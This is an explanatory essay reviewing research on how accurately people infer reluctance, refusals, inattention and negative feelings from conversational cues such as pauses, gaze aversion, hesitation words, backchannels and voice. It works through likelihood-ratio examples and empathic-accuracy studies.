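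That deals with the simplest version of the objection, but the control is incomplete. Kendrick and Holler measured each answer only as far as the first unit after the "yes" or "no", so an answer that turned into a long story could count as short. They also didn't include hesitation in that model. Auer and Zima did, but hesitation and length are part of how people deliver dispreferred answers, as Bea's refusal shows. An analysis that removes their influence may also remove some of the influence of preference.

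Auer and Zima, like Kendrick and Holler, found that a dispreferred answer to a yes/no question is more likely when the person answering looks away first. The probabilities above therefore hold whatever the reason people look away. But people may not look away *because* the answer is dispreferred. Auer and Zima can claim that looking away often means only that the answer will take some work, and that it is a poor sign of reluctance after a question like "What did you do at the weekend?" This fits older experiments, cited by Kendrick and Holler, in which people told to keep eye contact did worse on the experimental task than people who could look away as usual.

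A master's thesis on Dutch speakers, *Gaze Aversion and Response Preference in Dutch Face-to-Face Conversation* (Persyn, 2023), gives a further reason for caution. Persyn coded 1,182 answers from 34 pairs of people, leaving out questions that merely sought information and keeping proposals, requests and questions about opinions. This makes the data closer to the Saturday case than Kendrick and Holler's recordings are. The planned test found no reliable link between looking away and dispreferred answers (p = 0.42). When Persyn then separated answers in which the speaker's gaze shifted from those in which it stayed put, people giving dispreferred answers more often began by looking away, even if they looked back later. This fits Kendrick and Holler's stronger result for the first instant of the answer. But Persyn tried this second analysis only after the planned test had found no reliable link,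 and neither analysis covers looking away during the silence before the answer.

Persyn also coded the direction of the look. Dispreferred answers were more common after looks upward or diagonally downward than after looks to the side or straight down. But more than half of the answers were preferred whatever the direction, so an observer would gain little by tracking it.

People also look away for reasons unrelated to answering. Lazarov and Grimminger (2026), in *How are gaze aversions and mutual gaze related to the topical development*, found that looking away during explanations of a board game tended to accompany changes of topic. Boredom is another possible reason.

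### What people hear in a pause

In *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions*, Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006) played listeners simulated phone calls in which one friend asked another for something, such as a lift, and the other said "yeah" or "sure" after a silence of 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. The longer the silence, the less willing listeners judged the friend who answered to be. When the first speaker gave an opinion instead of asking a favour, a longer silence made the other's agreement sound weaker.

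Roberts and colleagues also varied the length and pitch of the "yeah" or "sure", and length was the stronger cue to unwillingness. Listeners tended to treat a drawn-out word as a sign of trouble when the silence before it was shorter than a second and therefore ambiguous.

Kohtz and Niebuhr (2017), in *How Long is Too Long?*, looked for the pause length at which listeners start to judge the speaker less favourably. Their 28 German listeners heard one person ask for a lift to the university and another answer "Ja, natürlich" ("Yes, of course"). They rated the second person as less willing the longer the pause before the answer, particularly beyond 600 milliseconds. Niebuhr's (2017) slides on the same experiment, *How to ask without a question and to reply without an answer*, report that the only significant drop between neighbouring pause lengths was from 600 to 800 milliseconds.

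Listeners' ratings depended on more than the threshold for pause length. At every pause length, they rated the answer as less willing when the speech was faster. They gave the lowest ratings when the recording had added street-café noise, even though a noisy café is a good reason to answer slowly.

Niebuhr relates the 600 milliseconds to the minimum time a person needs to respond to something unexpected. A later yes can't have been spontaneous, so listeners conclude that the speaker had to think twice. But a willing person would also answer late if they couldn't tell where the question was heading and began planning their answer only when it ended. Kendrick and Torreira point out that planning even a simple utterance takes at least 600 milliseconds, while the average gap between turns is 200 to 300. People must therefore usually begin planning an answer before the question is over.

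Answering immediately sounds generous when someone agrees to a request, but it makes an alibi sound rehearsed. Niebuhr collected lines from novels in which a character answers too fast and the other character knows it is a lie, then ran a similar experiment with the question "What did you do yesterday evening?" Pauses longer than a second counted against the person answering, and so did pauses shorter than half a second.

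In these experiments, listeners gave their ratings after hearing the answer. Bögels and colleagues tested whether a silence changes which answer people expect before they hear it. They took 120 real requests, offers, proposals and invitations from Dutch phone calls and spliced in a "yes" or a "no" after 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. While 32 people listened, the researchers recorded the N400, an electrical response of the brain that is larger when a word fits its context less well. After the short gap, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes". After the long gap, the difference disappeared. A second of silence apparently stopped listeners from expecting a yes without making them expect a no.

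A later experiment found even less change. In Barthel's *The limits of predictive looks*, 64 German speakers pressed a key as soon as they knew whether an answer was "yes" or "no". They were about 25 milliseconds faster for "yes", and the length of the silence before the answer made no difference. They also didn't look toward the "yes" and "no" boxes on the screen during the silence, so Barthel suspects they may have only reacted to the word, without predicting anything. Participants in both experiments overheard other people's calls, and Bögels and colleagues think the effects might be stronger for someone waiting to hear whether their own request has succeeded.

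Listeners may hold a pause against someone who didn't cause it. For example, a slow connection on a video call lengthens pauses, and the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics suggests that this leads people to expect negative answers to their requests. Listeners also judge pauses differently depending on whether the person answering is a native speaker, according to the University of Vienna (2025).

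### What a pause predicts

The researchers in these experiments inserted the pauses themselves, so the results cannot show that slow answers really are reluctant ones. Kendrick and Torreira instead measured the pauses before 195 real responses to requests, offers, invitations, suggestions and proposals in recorded phone calls. They classed 123 as acceptances and the other 72 as dispreferred, a category that included anything short of acceptance, such as suggesting a different day. For the most part, the dispreferred answers came no later than the acceptances, contrary to textbooks on conversation and the researchers' own expectation. The most common delay before the first word was about a quarter of a second for both.

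The difference was among the slowest answers. The first word came after about 700 milliseconds or more in 25% of dispreferred answers and 9% of acceptances. Of these 29 late answers, 18 (62%) were dispreferred and 11 were acceptances. The asker could infer almost nothing from an earlier answer, because 33% of those were dispreferred, compared with 37% of all answers.

Persyn found that dispreferred answers, such as refusals, came after 414 milliseconds on average and preferred ones after 294. A minority of very slow refusals could produce this gap, so the averages don't show that refusals generally come about a tenth of a second later.

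Delay was also a sign of hedging. In the phone calls, once the gap passed 300 milliseconds, a plain acceptance became less likely and a hedged answer, whether yes or no, became more likely. In one call, Ed proposes Thursday evening to Lesley. She says yes, then remembers that she is going out at about half past seven and adds that she'll be in before that. Kendrick and Torreira rightly count this as an acceptance, but Ed has also learned that Thursday is awkward for her.

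Listeners in Roberts and colleagues' experiment already rated a "sure" lower when it came after 600 milliseconds than when it came immediately. But in the phone calls, pauses of up to that length hardly distinguished acceptances from refusals. Listeners may have been responding to the link between delay and hedging, and expecting a "but" that wasn't in the recording.

### "Well", "um" and the breath before speaking

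The sounds at the start of an answer can be more informative than the silence before it. The table uses Kendrick and Torreira's counts for the same 195 phone responses, and the likelihood ratios and last column follow from those counts by Bayes' rule.

| Before or at the start of the answer | Share of dispreferred answers | Share of acceptances | Likelihood ratio | Chance the answer is dispreferred (37% base rate) | Same, with a 10% base rate |
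|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Well" | 29% | 5% | 6.0 | 78% | 40% |
| "Um" | 19% | 6% | 3.4 | 67% | 27% |
| First word after about 700 ms | 25% | 9% | 2.8 | 62% | 24% |
| Audible in-breath | 44% | 17% | 2.6 | 60% | 22% |
| No "well", "um" or in-breath | 35% | 76% | 0.5 | 21% | 5% |

"Well" is the strongest of these cues, though it barely counts as nonverbal because it is a word. An "um" is about as informative as a look away at the start of an answer. An in-breath is weaker but much more common. None of these cues makes a refusal more likely than not when refusals are rare. The sounds often occur in the same answer, so they don't count as separate evidence.

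People may misjudge the in-breath. On the phone, a refusal was more likely after an in-breath, but Kohtz and Niebuhr's German listeners rated an answer as more willing when they heard the person breathe in before it than when the pause was silent. Both findings can be right, because the listeners knew that the answer was yes, while a caller who has heard only the breath doesn't. For the listeners, the breath may have been reassuring evidence that the person had been getting ready to speak and wasn't looking for a way to say no.

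Breathing also complicates the measurement of pauses, because people often breathe in while the other person is still finishing a sentence. When Kendrick and Torreira measured up to the first sound of any kind, including a breath, the typical refusal in the phone calls came slightly sooner than the typical acceptance. When they measured up to the first word, the two came at about the same time. The typical refusal came clearly later, at about 600 milliseconds compared with 300, only when they also skipped any "um" or "well". Bea's reply to the offer of coffee begins after 151 milliseconds by the first method and 767 by the last. Two people or programs could therefore time the same answer correctly and disagree about whether it was late.

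### Dispreferred answers and discomfort

The figures for gaze, pauses and hesitation, like the viewers' guesses about faces, describe a person's answer, not their reaction to being asked. Of the 184 questions in Kendrick and Holler's study, 119 asked for information or confirmation and only one was a request. In one exchange, a speaker tells Catherine, "all your family's in England I expect." Catherine looks away, says "no, Australia" with a breath of laughter, and looks back. Looking away correctly predicted a dispreferred answer, but there is no sign that the remark bothered her.

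A preferred answer can be very uncomfortable to give. In the example that opens Bögels and colleagues' paper, a member of Toronto's city council asked the mayor, Rob Ford, in 2013 whether he had bought illegal drugs in the last two years. Ford was silent for eight seconds, then said "Yes I have." The question was worded to favor a yes, so grammatically Ford gave the preferred response.

The colleague's "sure" was also a preferred response, but the colleague may have agreed reluctantly. Roberts and colleagues' results suggest that most people would infer reluctance from a second of silence. Kendrick and Torreira's counts can't confirm that inference, because they counted both reluctant and delighted agreement as acceptance.

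Looking away before an answer is weaker evidence of discomfort than of a dispreferred answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose people are uncomfortable during 40% of their dispreferred answers and 10% of their preferred ones. In Kendrick and Holler's recordings, 33% of answers were dispreferred, so about 20% of all answers would involve discomfort. After a look away, 51% were dispreferred, so the chance of discomfort would be about 25%, an increase of only five percentage points. This assumes that looking away is related to discomfort only through the kind of answer that follows. Adam Kendon, whose 1967 study of gaze in conversation Kendrick and Holler build on, thought that people also look away out of embarrassment. If he was right, the increase would be larger, but Kendrick and Holler's study can't show this because it recorded where people looked and what they said, not how they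 felt.

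## Detecting disengagement

Suppose the first colleague, after hearing "sure", explains the new holiday rota for four minutes. The other colleague looks at the speaker, nods, and occasionally says "mm-hm". The speaker hasn't asked a question, so there is no pause before an answer to time. The speaker can only judge whether the colleague is interested, or even following, from how the colleague behaves while listening.

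Most people have a clear idea of what a disengaged listener looks like. *How do people perceive listeners?* describes an imaginary speed date with a poor listener, who looks around the room and seems bored. People also notice when a listener stops nodding or nods at odd moments, goes still, or starts replying with only "right" and "yeah". The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who studies how conversations end, mentions shifting about, breaking eye contact and failing to return a question. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *When Is It Time To Say Goodbye?* (2021), he called these signs "pretty ambiguous".

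A listener can disengage without reacting negatively to what the speaker said. For example, a mention of Portugal may remind them that they have flights to book, and their mind may wander. A bored listener may still follow every word because there will be questions afterwards.

### What a nod is worth

Backchannels such as nods and "mm-hm"s can show that a listener is paying attention, understands, agrees, or has some feeling about what the speaker said. But even attentive listeners skip many opportunities to give them. De Kok and Heylen (2012), in *Analyzing nonverbal listener responses using parallel recordings of multiple listeners*, measured this by having three people listen to the same speaker at once over a video link. The speaker could see only one of them, and each was meant to believe they were the only listener. All three had a reason to concentrate, because they had to answer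 questions about the content afterwards.

The researchers found 1,715 moments when at least one of the three listeners responded. Only one listener responded at 1,125 of these moments, and all three did at 128. On average, each listener responded at 47% of the moments. The true share of missed opportunities is probably higher than 53%, since the count leaves out opportunities that all three listeners missed. A speaker who takes one missing nod as a sign of boredom will therefore often misjudge people who are listening.

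Bad timing is hard to recognize too. On average, responses began 81 milliseconds after the start of the speaker's nearest pause, but with a standard deviation of 809 milliseconds. If the listeners had responded at random moments, the standard deviation would have been 956 milliseconds, which is not much larger. Responses clustered more tightly at moments when all three listeners reacted, but the standard deviation was still about half a second, so a nod that seems late may be ordinary.

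Nodding isn't much more informative than not nodding, because a listener can nod without following the conversation. De Kok and Heylen think listeners probably respond to the end of a grammatical clause, which a pause often follows. Someone can hear that a clause has ended without taking in what it meant, so the colleague could nod through the whole rota. The linguist Wolfram Bublitz warned in 1988 that habitual responses like "yeah" can be "perfect devices for pretending to listen" (quoted in UCLA Anderson Review's *The Listening Gap*).

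In the doctoral dissertation *From Conversation to Connection*, Collins (2024) divides listening into attention, processing and expression. The listener attends to what the speaker says, interprets it, and then shows that they have done both. Nods, eye contact, backchannels and laughter belong to expression, and a polite person can perform them without having attended to or interpreted what was said.

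### How often speakers notice a lapse

*Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation* (Collins, Minson and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people can tell whether someone is listening, using five studies with 1,225 participants in total. UCLA Anderson Review reports the results of each study.

In the first study, 200 people talked in pairs on 25-minute video calls. Every five minutes they privately reported whether they were listening or whether they thought their partner was. People's minds wandered 24% of the time. Speakers judged their partner's attention correctly 70% of the time. But when a partner reported that their mind had wandered, nearly 80% of speakers reported at the same moment that they felt heard.

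Both results can be true because partners were listening most of the time, so speakers could often be right just by assuming their partner was listening. The table shows 100 judgments reconstructed from the published percentages.

| | Speaker thinks partner is not listening | Speaker thinks partner is listening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's mind is wandering | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Partner is listening | 11 | 65 | 76 |
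| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Speakers were right in 70 of 100 cases (5 + 65) and missed 19 of the 24 lapses. Someone who always assumed the partner was listening would have been right in 76 cases. When speakers suspected a lapse, they were right in 5 of 16 cases (31%), compared with a base rate of 24%. When they felt heard, their partner's mind was wandering in 19 of 84 cases (23%), so feeling heard was almost no evidence that the partner was listening. The published figures are rounded, so the smaller numbers in the table could be off by a few, but no plausible correction would make these speakers good judges.

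They suspected 16 lapses when there were 24, but more suspicion alone wouldn't have helped much because their hit rate was about 21% and their false-alarm rate about 14%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

In another study, the researchers controlled what listeners attended to, so they did not have to depend on self-reports. They had 302 people talk in pairs, in person, for five minutes while a screen in the room played commercials. One person in each pair sat with their back to the screen. The researchers told the other to listen attentively, concentrate on the commercials, or watch the commercials while pretending to listen.

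On a six-point scale, speakers rated the attentiveness of the partners who concentrated on the commercials at 5.18 on average, compared with 5.36 and 5.42 for the other two groups. The distracted partners had predicted only 4.78. Nobody had told them to pretend to pay attention, so ordinary manners may have been enough to hide most of their inattention.

All these ratings are close to the top of the scale, and some speakers may have noticed their partner watching television but rated them generously anyway. Generosity is a less likely explanation for the errors of outside observers, who had no relationship with the listener to protect. Collins and colleagues showed 300 observers one-minute clips of the conversations, gave them tips on cues such as nodding and smiling, and asked which instruction each listener had received. The observers were right 37% of the time, compared with the 33% expected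 from guessing. They judged 76% of all listeners to be attentive, and 75% of those told to concentrate on the commercials. However, the clips were short, and the observers did not know how these people normally listened.

Listeners can look engaged even when they can't make out what the speaker is saying. Researchers put more than 300 people into pairs for ten-minute video calls and garbled none, 25%, 50% or 75% of what the listener heard. The listeners had an incentive to act as if they could hear everything, and the speakers didn't know about the garbling. On a seven-point scale, speakers rated the engagement of listeners who heard everything at 6.22 and of those who heard only a quarter at 6.00. Speakers felt less heard, validated and cared about only when 75% of their words were garbled. These listeners weren't bored and were probably working quite hard, so the result is weaker evidence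 that people who have stopped trying can also look engaged.

In one study, 90 people listened to one story attentively and to another while music played, and some were told to focus on the lyrics. A few minutes later, they watched ten-second muted clips of themselves and tried to tell which story they had been listening to. They were wrong 36% of the time and mistook nearly half of the clips from the distracted story for attentive listening.

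Collins and colleagues suggest that speakers overestimate attention at least partly because attentive and inattentive listeners behave in largely the same way. The muted clips support a slightly weaker conclusion. Participants chose correctly between the two options 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If half the clips came from each story, they recognized just over half of the distracted ones and mistook about a quarter of the attentive ones for distracted. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, similar to that of looking away before a dispreferred answer. Some sign of inattention may have been visible, at least to someone who knows the face well. But participants were judging their own behavior from minutes earlier, and may have remembered the moment.

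### Whether words are better evidence

*The effects of listening on speaker and listener* treats open questions and paraphrases as ways of conveying comprehension, and eye contact, posture and nods as ways of conveying attention. Collins (2022), in *When listening is spoken*, argues that people should show they are listening in words, partly because verbal signs "cannot be faked". Paraphrasing an explanation, for example, is difficult for someone who hasn't heard it.

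Speakers often don't notice when a reply doesn't fit the conversation. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014), pairs of students discussed a cartoon by text message for 15 minutes. Four times, the software secretly connected each student for 30 seconds to someone from another pair, who was discussing a different cartoon. A student might receive a message about a celebrity who wasn't in their cartoon. Depending on the analysis, between 27% and 42% of participants did not realize they had been connected to someone else.

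Each experiment was small, with 20 students, and the researchers excluded a few whose answers contradicted one another. Four judges who read the transcripts, knowing what the researchers had done, misclassified only one of the 20 crossed transcripts from the first experiment and four of the 20 from the second. Collins and colleagues' outside observers also knew what to look for, but they did barely better than chance with nods and smiles. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that speakers overlook evidence in the words of a conversation, and that a polite listener's face may show little evidence at all.

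### Disagreement mistaken for inattention

Speakers also doubt people who have listened well. In *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening*, Ren and Schaumberg (2024) identify disagreement as one cause, based on 11 studies with 3,396 adults. They kept the listener's behaviour the same, or varied it separately from agreement, and revealed only after the conversation whether the listener agreed. Speakers consistently rated listeners who disagreed as worse listeners, even after the researchers controlled for how likable the listeners seemed.

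*Disagreement is often mistaken for bad listening* (Young, 2024) describes one of these studies, in which students gave their views on a campus issue in a video meeting. The listener was an actor trained to make eye contact, nod occasionally, and say things like "makes sense". Afterwards, each student saw a form that the listener had supposedly filled in. On every form, the listener reported understanding the student and finding them thoughtful, but on some the listener strongly agreed with the student's views and on others strongly disagreed.

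The students rated the actor's listening lower when the form expressed disagreement, but they generally still thought the actor had listened well. The actor's behavior during the meeting can't explain the difference, because the students didn't learn of the disagreement until the meeting was over. They must have reinterpreted nods and eye contact that they had already seen.

Ren and Schaumberg's explanation is that speakers believe they are right, so if their argument doesn't persuade someone, they conclude that the person can't have taken it in. In another of the studies, people recorded their opinions on a political or social topic and received feedback from a supposed reviewer. They rated reviewers who agreed but clearly hadn't paid close attention as better listeners than reviewers who had paid attention but disagreed.

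There was only one study in which speakers thought that listeners who disagreed had listened well. Those listeners expressed respect and interest and explained in general terms why they disagreed. But the speakers took this as a sign of partial agreement, so the listeners had come across as attentive by making their disagreement less clear. Ren and Schaumberg suspect that it may be "prohibitively difficult" to convey attention and disagreement at the same time.

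Someone who wasn't listening needs to hear the explanation again, while someone who disagrees needs an answer to their objection. If a colleague says that a new rota won't work, the speaker may wrongly assume that the colleague wasn't listening and explain the rota again, starting from January.

### Knowing when someone wants to leave

People who want a conversation to end usually don't say so. Mastroianni and three other psychologists asked people after a conversation whether and when they had felt ready for it to end. Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* (2021) gives the main results. In an online survey of just over 800 people about their latest conversation, mostly with a partner, relative or friend, about 66% had felt ready to stop at some point. In the laboratory, 252 strangers talked in pairs for one to 45 minutes, and almost 69% had felt ready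 to stop at some point.

Only about 2% of the laboratory conversations ended when both people wanted them to, and in about 46%, both had wanted to stop sooner. The length of a conversation is therefore poor evidence that anyone is enjoying it, which is a problem for people who train systems to keep users talking.

The strangers also guessed when their partner had wanted to stop, and on average they were wrong by about 64% of the conversation's length, or 19 minutes in a half-hour conversation. *Nobody Knows When to Stop Talking* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2018), a poster of early results from 133 pairs, reports an easier test, in which participants guessed whether their partner had *ever* wanted to leave. They were right 63% of the time. Almost half of the people in that analysis had never wanted to leave, so always answering "yes" would have been right a little more than half the time. If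 69% had wanted to leave, as in the published count, always answering "yes" would have been right more often than the participants were.

Participants guessed both too early and too late when their partner wanted to leave, so they weren't simply too optimistic about their own company. They thought they and their partner wanted to leave six minutes apart, but the real gap averaged 13 minutes. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people start from the time they themselves wanted to leave and adjust too little for the other person. If so, participants relied more on their own boredom than on their partner's fidgeting or wandering gaze.

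People sometimes wrongly think their partner wants to leave. In 10% of the laboratory pairs, one person ended the conversation even though both would have liked to continue. Mastroianni thinks at least one person in these pairs probably believed the other wanted to go and politely let them.

*When Politics Gets Personal*, a study of how students handle political conversations, describes students who deliberately signal that they want to stop. Andrew shrugs or rolls his eyes. Grace says that a certain look from the other person means "it's time to drop it". An eye-roll meant to be seen is much easier to interpret than a glance at the door that the person hoped to conceal. A listener who is trying to be kind may avoid such signals, so their absence is weak evidence that the listener wants to continue.

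Mastroianni believes that wrong guesses happen more because people hide the cues well than because their partners read them badly, and that this is true of friends and family as well as strangers. The evidence doesn't settle this. Guesses could be checked only in the laboratory study, which paired strangers, because the survey questioned just one person from each conversation. The error figures also compare what people wanted with what their partners guessed, so they can't separate signs that were hidden from signs that were missed. Schroeder (2021), in *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor*, adds that the wish to leave may pass. Someone who felt ready to go after ten minutes may have become interested again after twelve, so a partner who saw no sign of impatience at the end may have been right.

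## Combining the cues: how accurate people are overall

Besides the look toward the window and the one-second pause, the first colleague had the "sure" and how it sounded, the second colleague's face, and some knowledge of that person to go on. Together, these might make up for the weakness of each cue.

In the 1990s, the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed what is now the most common test of how well people read others when all the cues are available. It measures empathic accuracy, which is how closely one person's guess about another's thoughts and feelings matches the other's own report.

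### Ickes's procedure

Two people talk while a camera records them. Afterwards, each watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a particular thought or feeling, and writes down what it was and when it occurred. Each then watches again, with the recording stopped at the moments the other person marked, and writes down what they think the other person was thinking or feeling. Coders compare each guess with the original entry and award points for similarity, usually from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 3. Researchers convert the total to a percentage of the maximum, so scores can run from 0 to 100. In another version, people who took no part in the conversation watch the recording and guess, which lets researchers test many perceivers on the same material.

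*Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007) gives an example of the scoring. At one point in a recording, the person on screen had reported feeling "BORED!" A perceiver who guessed that the person was probably interested got 0 points, one who wrote "calm, just listening; no emotion" got 1, and one who said the person felt bored and uncomfortable got the full 2. This scoring is generous if the goal is to detect negative reactions, because the perceiver who got 1 point missed the boredom entirely.

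In the Meet Innovators interview *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?* (2011), Ickes put the average score at about 20 for two strangers and 30 for close friends. Married couples do about as well as best friends. The baseline is about 5, and nobody in his research has come near 100.

These scores can't be converted into a hit rate for negative reactions. They give partial credit, so a score of 20 could come from getting one guess in five exactly right or two in five half right. The task is also harder than deciding whether someone reacted badly to a remark. If someone was annoyed about the time and the perceiver guesses that they were annoyed about the money, the perceiver loses points but has still spotted the annoyance.

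Friends seem to do better mainly because they know more about each other. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* cites a study in which male friends were more accurate than male strangers, and neither similar personalities nor a more involved conversation explained the difference. The friends were better at following thoughts about events in another place or time. A friend who knows that the colleague coaches a football team on Saturdays is much more likely to guess what the look toward the window was about.

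Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025) review this research in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*. They find strong support for three influences on a perceiver's accuracy, which are knowing the person, having correct general ideas about people in that position, and using what the person says, but they do not list skill at reading faces among them.

### Words, voice and picture

Hall and Schmid Mast tested how much each kind of cue contributes. They recorded pairs of students arguing about the most influential films of the past ten years. In each pair, the student who got more of their own choices onto the final list won $2. The researchers took 16 excerpts of about half a minute from the recordings, each ending at a moment when a student had reported a thought or feeling. Another 197 students then guessed that thought or feeling from the full video, the sound alone, a written transcript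 or silent video. The table gives the results for the 72 students who received the usual instruction to infer "thoughts and feelings".

| What perceivers had | Average points (maximum 32) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound | 9.06 | 28% |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 28% |
| Transcript only | 6.12 | 19% |
| Silent picture | 4.15 | 13% |

Even silent video gave perceivers some information, since they scored above the average of 1.89 points, or 6%, that the researchers found when they scored a sample of guesses against the wrong excerpts. Words contributed most overall. Perceivers did better with sound than with the transcript, so tone and timing helped too. The picture contributed least, and adding it to the sound raised scores by only 0.2 of a point. Scores were lowest for silent video, but not significantly lower than for the transcript, so the evidence that words helped more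 than the picture comes mainly from comparing silent video with all three formats that included words.

Hall and Schmid Mast asked 19 adults who were not psychologists whether nonverbal cues express feelings more than thoughts. Ten thought so, and none thought the opposite. In the experiment, the correlation between how easy an excerpt was with full video and how easy it was with silent video was .47 when perceivers were inferring only feelings and about zero when they were inferring thoughts. This suggests that people pay more attention to the picture when looking for feelings, although with only 16 excerpts the .47 is not statistically significant. The order of the four formats also stayed the same, so attending to the picture did not make it the best source.

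The procedure may exaggerate how much words help. Targets (the people whose thoughts and feelings others guess) hear their own words on the recording before they report what they were thinking, which may influence the report. Hall and Schmid Mast consider this unlikely because they told targets to report only what they remembered experiencing at the time, but they can't rule it out.

Words also help most when people say what they are thinking. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) had 326 White American students watch interviews with men who had grown up in the Middle East and guess what the men were thinking. The students scored only 9 out of 100 on average, but those whose guesses stayed closer to the men's words were more accurate. The benefit was larger when the men's thoughts matched what they were saying. For example, one man said he was trying to think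 of a word in English and reported thinking the same thing. Most of the thoughts matched the men's words much less closely.

A listener reacting to someone else's remark may say nothing. In the Saturday case, the colleague said only "sure", and might have said it whether or not the request was welcome. Research on empathic accuracy shows that words are the best evidence when there are plenty of them, but not that a single polite word is better evidence than the speaker's voice.

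### Whether it helps not to look

If the picture adds so little, it might be a distraction. *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus, 2017) tested this in five experiments with 1,772 participants. Participants rated how strongly another person felt each of several emotions, instead of writing down guesses. Kraus compared these ratings with the person's own, so a smaller difference meant greater accuracy.

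In one of Kraus's experiments, 266 strangers talked in pairs about films and food, once with the lights on and once in complete darkness. They judged their partner's emotions slightly better in the dark. The dark may have made them try harder, so Kraus had a separate group judge the emotions in recordings of the dark conversations, which a night-vision camera had filmed. Those who only heard the recordings were more accurate than those who also saw the picture.

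In another experiment, strangers discussed difficulties at work in two calls, one with the camera on and one with it off. People were more accurate with the camera off, and reported paying more attention to the voice. But this advantage appeared only when the call without video came second. Averaged over the two orders, the error fell from about 1.28 points in the first conversation to 1.07 in the second, a larger improvement than switching off the camera produced. People may have improved with practice or come to know their partner, or the second topic may have been easier to judge.

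The final experiment showed that tone can matter more than words. Participants judged friends who were teasing each other, and those who heard only a monotonous computer voice reading the transcript did worse than those who watched the silent video. Hall and Schmid Mast found the opposite order, perhaps because an affectionate insult sounds like a real one when a computer reads it.

Kraus's main finding does not support a practical recommendation. In the four experiments with reported average errors, leaving out the picture reduced the error by only 0.10 to 0.14 points on eight- or nine-point scales. *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018), a published comment that reanalyses the data from all five experiments, concludes that the advantage is too small to matter in practice. The result also depends on how accuracy is scored. When Kraus scored it in the article's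 supplement as the correlation between the perceiver's pattern of ratings and the other person's, the advantage was significant in only two of the five experiments, though all the differences were in the same direction.

Other studies have not found this advantage for sound alone. Kraus cites two earlier studies, including Hall and Schmid Mast's, in which people did about as well with sound alone as with sound and picture, and a third in which they did worse with sound alone. He suggests that the two that found no difference were too small to detect an effect of this size. In *Differential impacts of audiovisual information on empathic accuracy in people with schizophrenia* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the 50 healthy participants tracked a storyteller's emotions about equally well with and without the picture, for both happy and unhappy stories. This test is weak because each format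 had only one happy and one unhappy story.

People probably don't read others better when they can only hear them, as on the telephone, but they don't seem to do much worse either. In a study of 51 couples, *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* (Steinebach, Stein and Schnell, 2025), partners could even judge each other's mood to some extent from text messages.

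### Which way the errors run

*The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* describes the usual distinction between tracking accuracy, which is how closely a judgment moves with the other person's own report, and directional bias, which is the tendency to judge too high or too low. Someone who always rates a partner's anger two points too high may still follow each rise and fall perfectly.

*Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions* (Zoppolat, Overall and colleagues, 2025) measured both in couples discussing a disagreement. In the first study, 121 Dutch couples talked for seven minutes about a conflict of interests, such as whose family to visit for the holidays. Each partner then watched the recording and rated their own and the other's anger from 1 to 7 for every 30 seconds.

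On average, people judged their partner's anger at almost exactly the right level. Women slightly underestimated it, and men tended to overestimate it, though the men's error could have been due to chance. But people tracked changes in anger poorly. Their estimates rose by only 0.08 of a point when their partner's anger was one point higher, compared with 0.35 when their own anger was one point higher.

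In the second study, 138 couples in New Zealand rated negative emotions once, just after discussing a serious problem in their relationship. They slightly overestimated how bad their partner felt, by 0.11 of a point. Their estimates tracked their partner's feelings better than in the first study (0.31), but their own feelings still influenced the estimates more (0.59).

Using one's own feelings as a guide is reasonable, because people in the same argument often feel similar things. In the second study, the partners' negative emotions correlated at .53. The method works badly when feelings differ, as they often do when one person asks a favour and the other has to do it. A cheerful person who asks for a Saturday shift may therefore assume that the colleague is fairly cheerful too.

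People may also prefer not to know that their partner is reacting badly. Earlier research cited in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* found that people became less accurate when an accurate reading would threaten their relationship. Someone with nobody else to cover their Saturday shift could have a similar reason to overlook a reluctant "sure", though that research only concerned couples.

People judge pain much more accurately. In *Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions*, observers' ratings of another person's pain correlated with that person's own ratings at .65 during live video calls and .64 when observers watched recordings. On a 0-to-100 scale, the average error was within two points of zero in both cases. The similar results are some evidence that findings from recordings apply to live calls. But people usually have less reason to hide pain than to hide their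 dislike of a manager's idea.

After a conversation, people tend to underestimate how much the other person liked them and enjoyed their company. The psychologists Erica Boothby, Gus Cooney and colleagues described this "liking gap" in 2018. They found it among strangers in a laboratory, members of the public at a workshop, and first-year students who lived together, among whom it lasted for several months.

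People make the opposite error about unhappiness that has nothing to do with them. Alexander Jordan and colleagues found in 2011 that students underestimated how often their peers, even those they knew well, had negative emotions, partly because people hide negative feelings more than positive ones. The speakers who missed most of their partners' lapses of attention were also too optimistic.

Both errors can occur in the same conversation. The first colleague may leave thinking they have annoyed the other person, who in fact likes them, and still underestimate how much that person minds losing a Saturday. Advice to worry less about other people's reactions would correct the first error but make the second worse.

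### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding a second cue often improves accuracy much less than that cue's accuracy on its own would suggest. In Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment, perceivers who watched silent video scored 2.26 points higher than mismatched guesses did, but adding the picture to the sound raised scores only 0.20 points above sound alone. Perceivers may have ignored the picture once they could hear the conversation, or the picture may have mostly repeated information already in the sound.

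In the earlier example of 100 requests, the listener looks away after 12 of the 20 that get a negative reaction and 16 of the 80 that don't. A negative reaction is therefore 43% likely when the listener looks away. Suppose the listener also pauses after 12 of the 20 and 16 of the 80, so each cue has a likelihood ratio of 3. An observer who treats the two cues as separate evidence multiplies the prior odds of 1/4 by 3 twice, gets 9/4, and concludes that a negative reaction is 69% likely.

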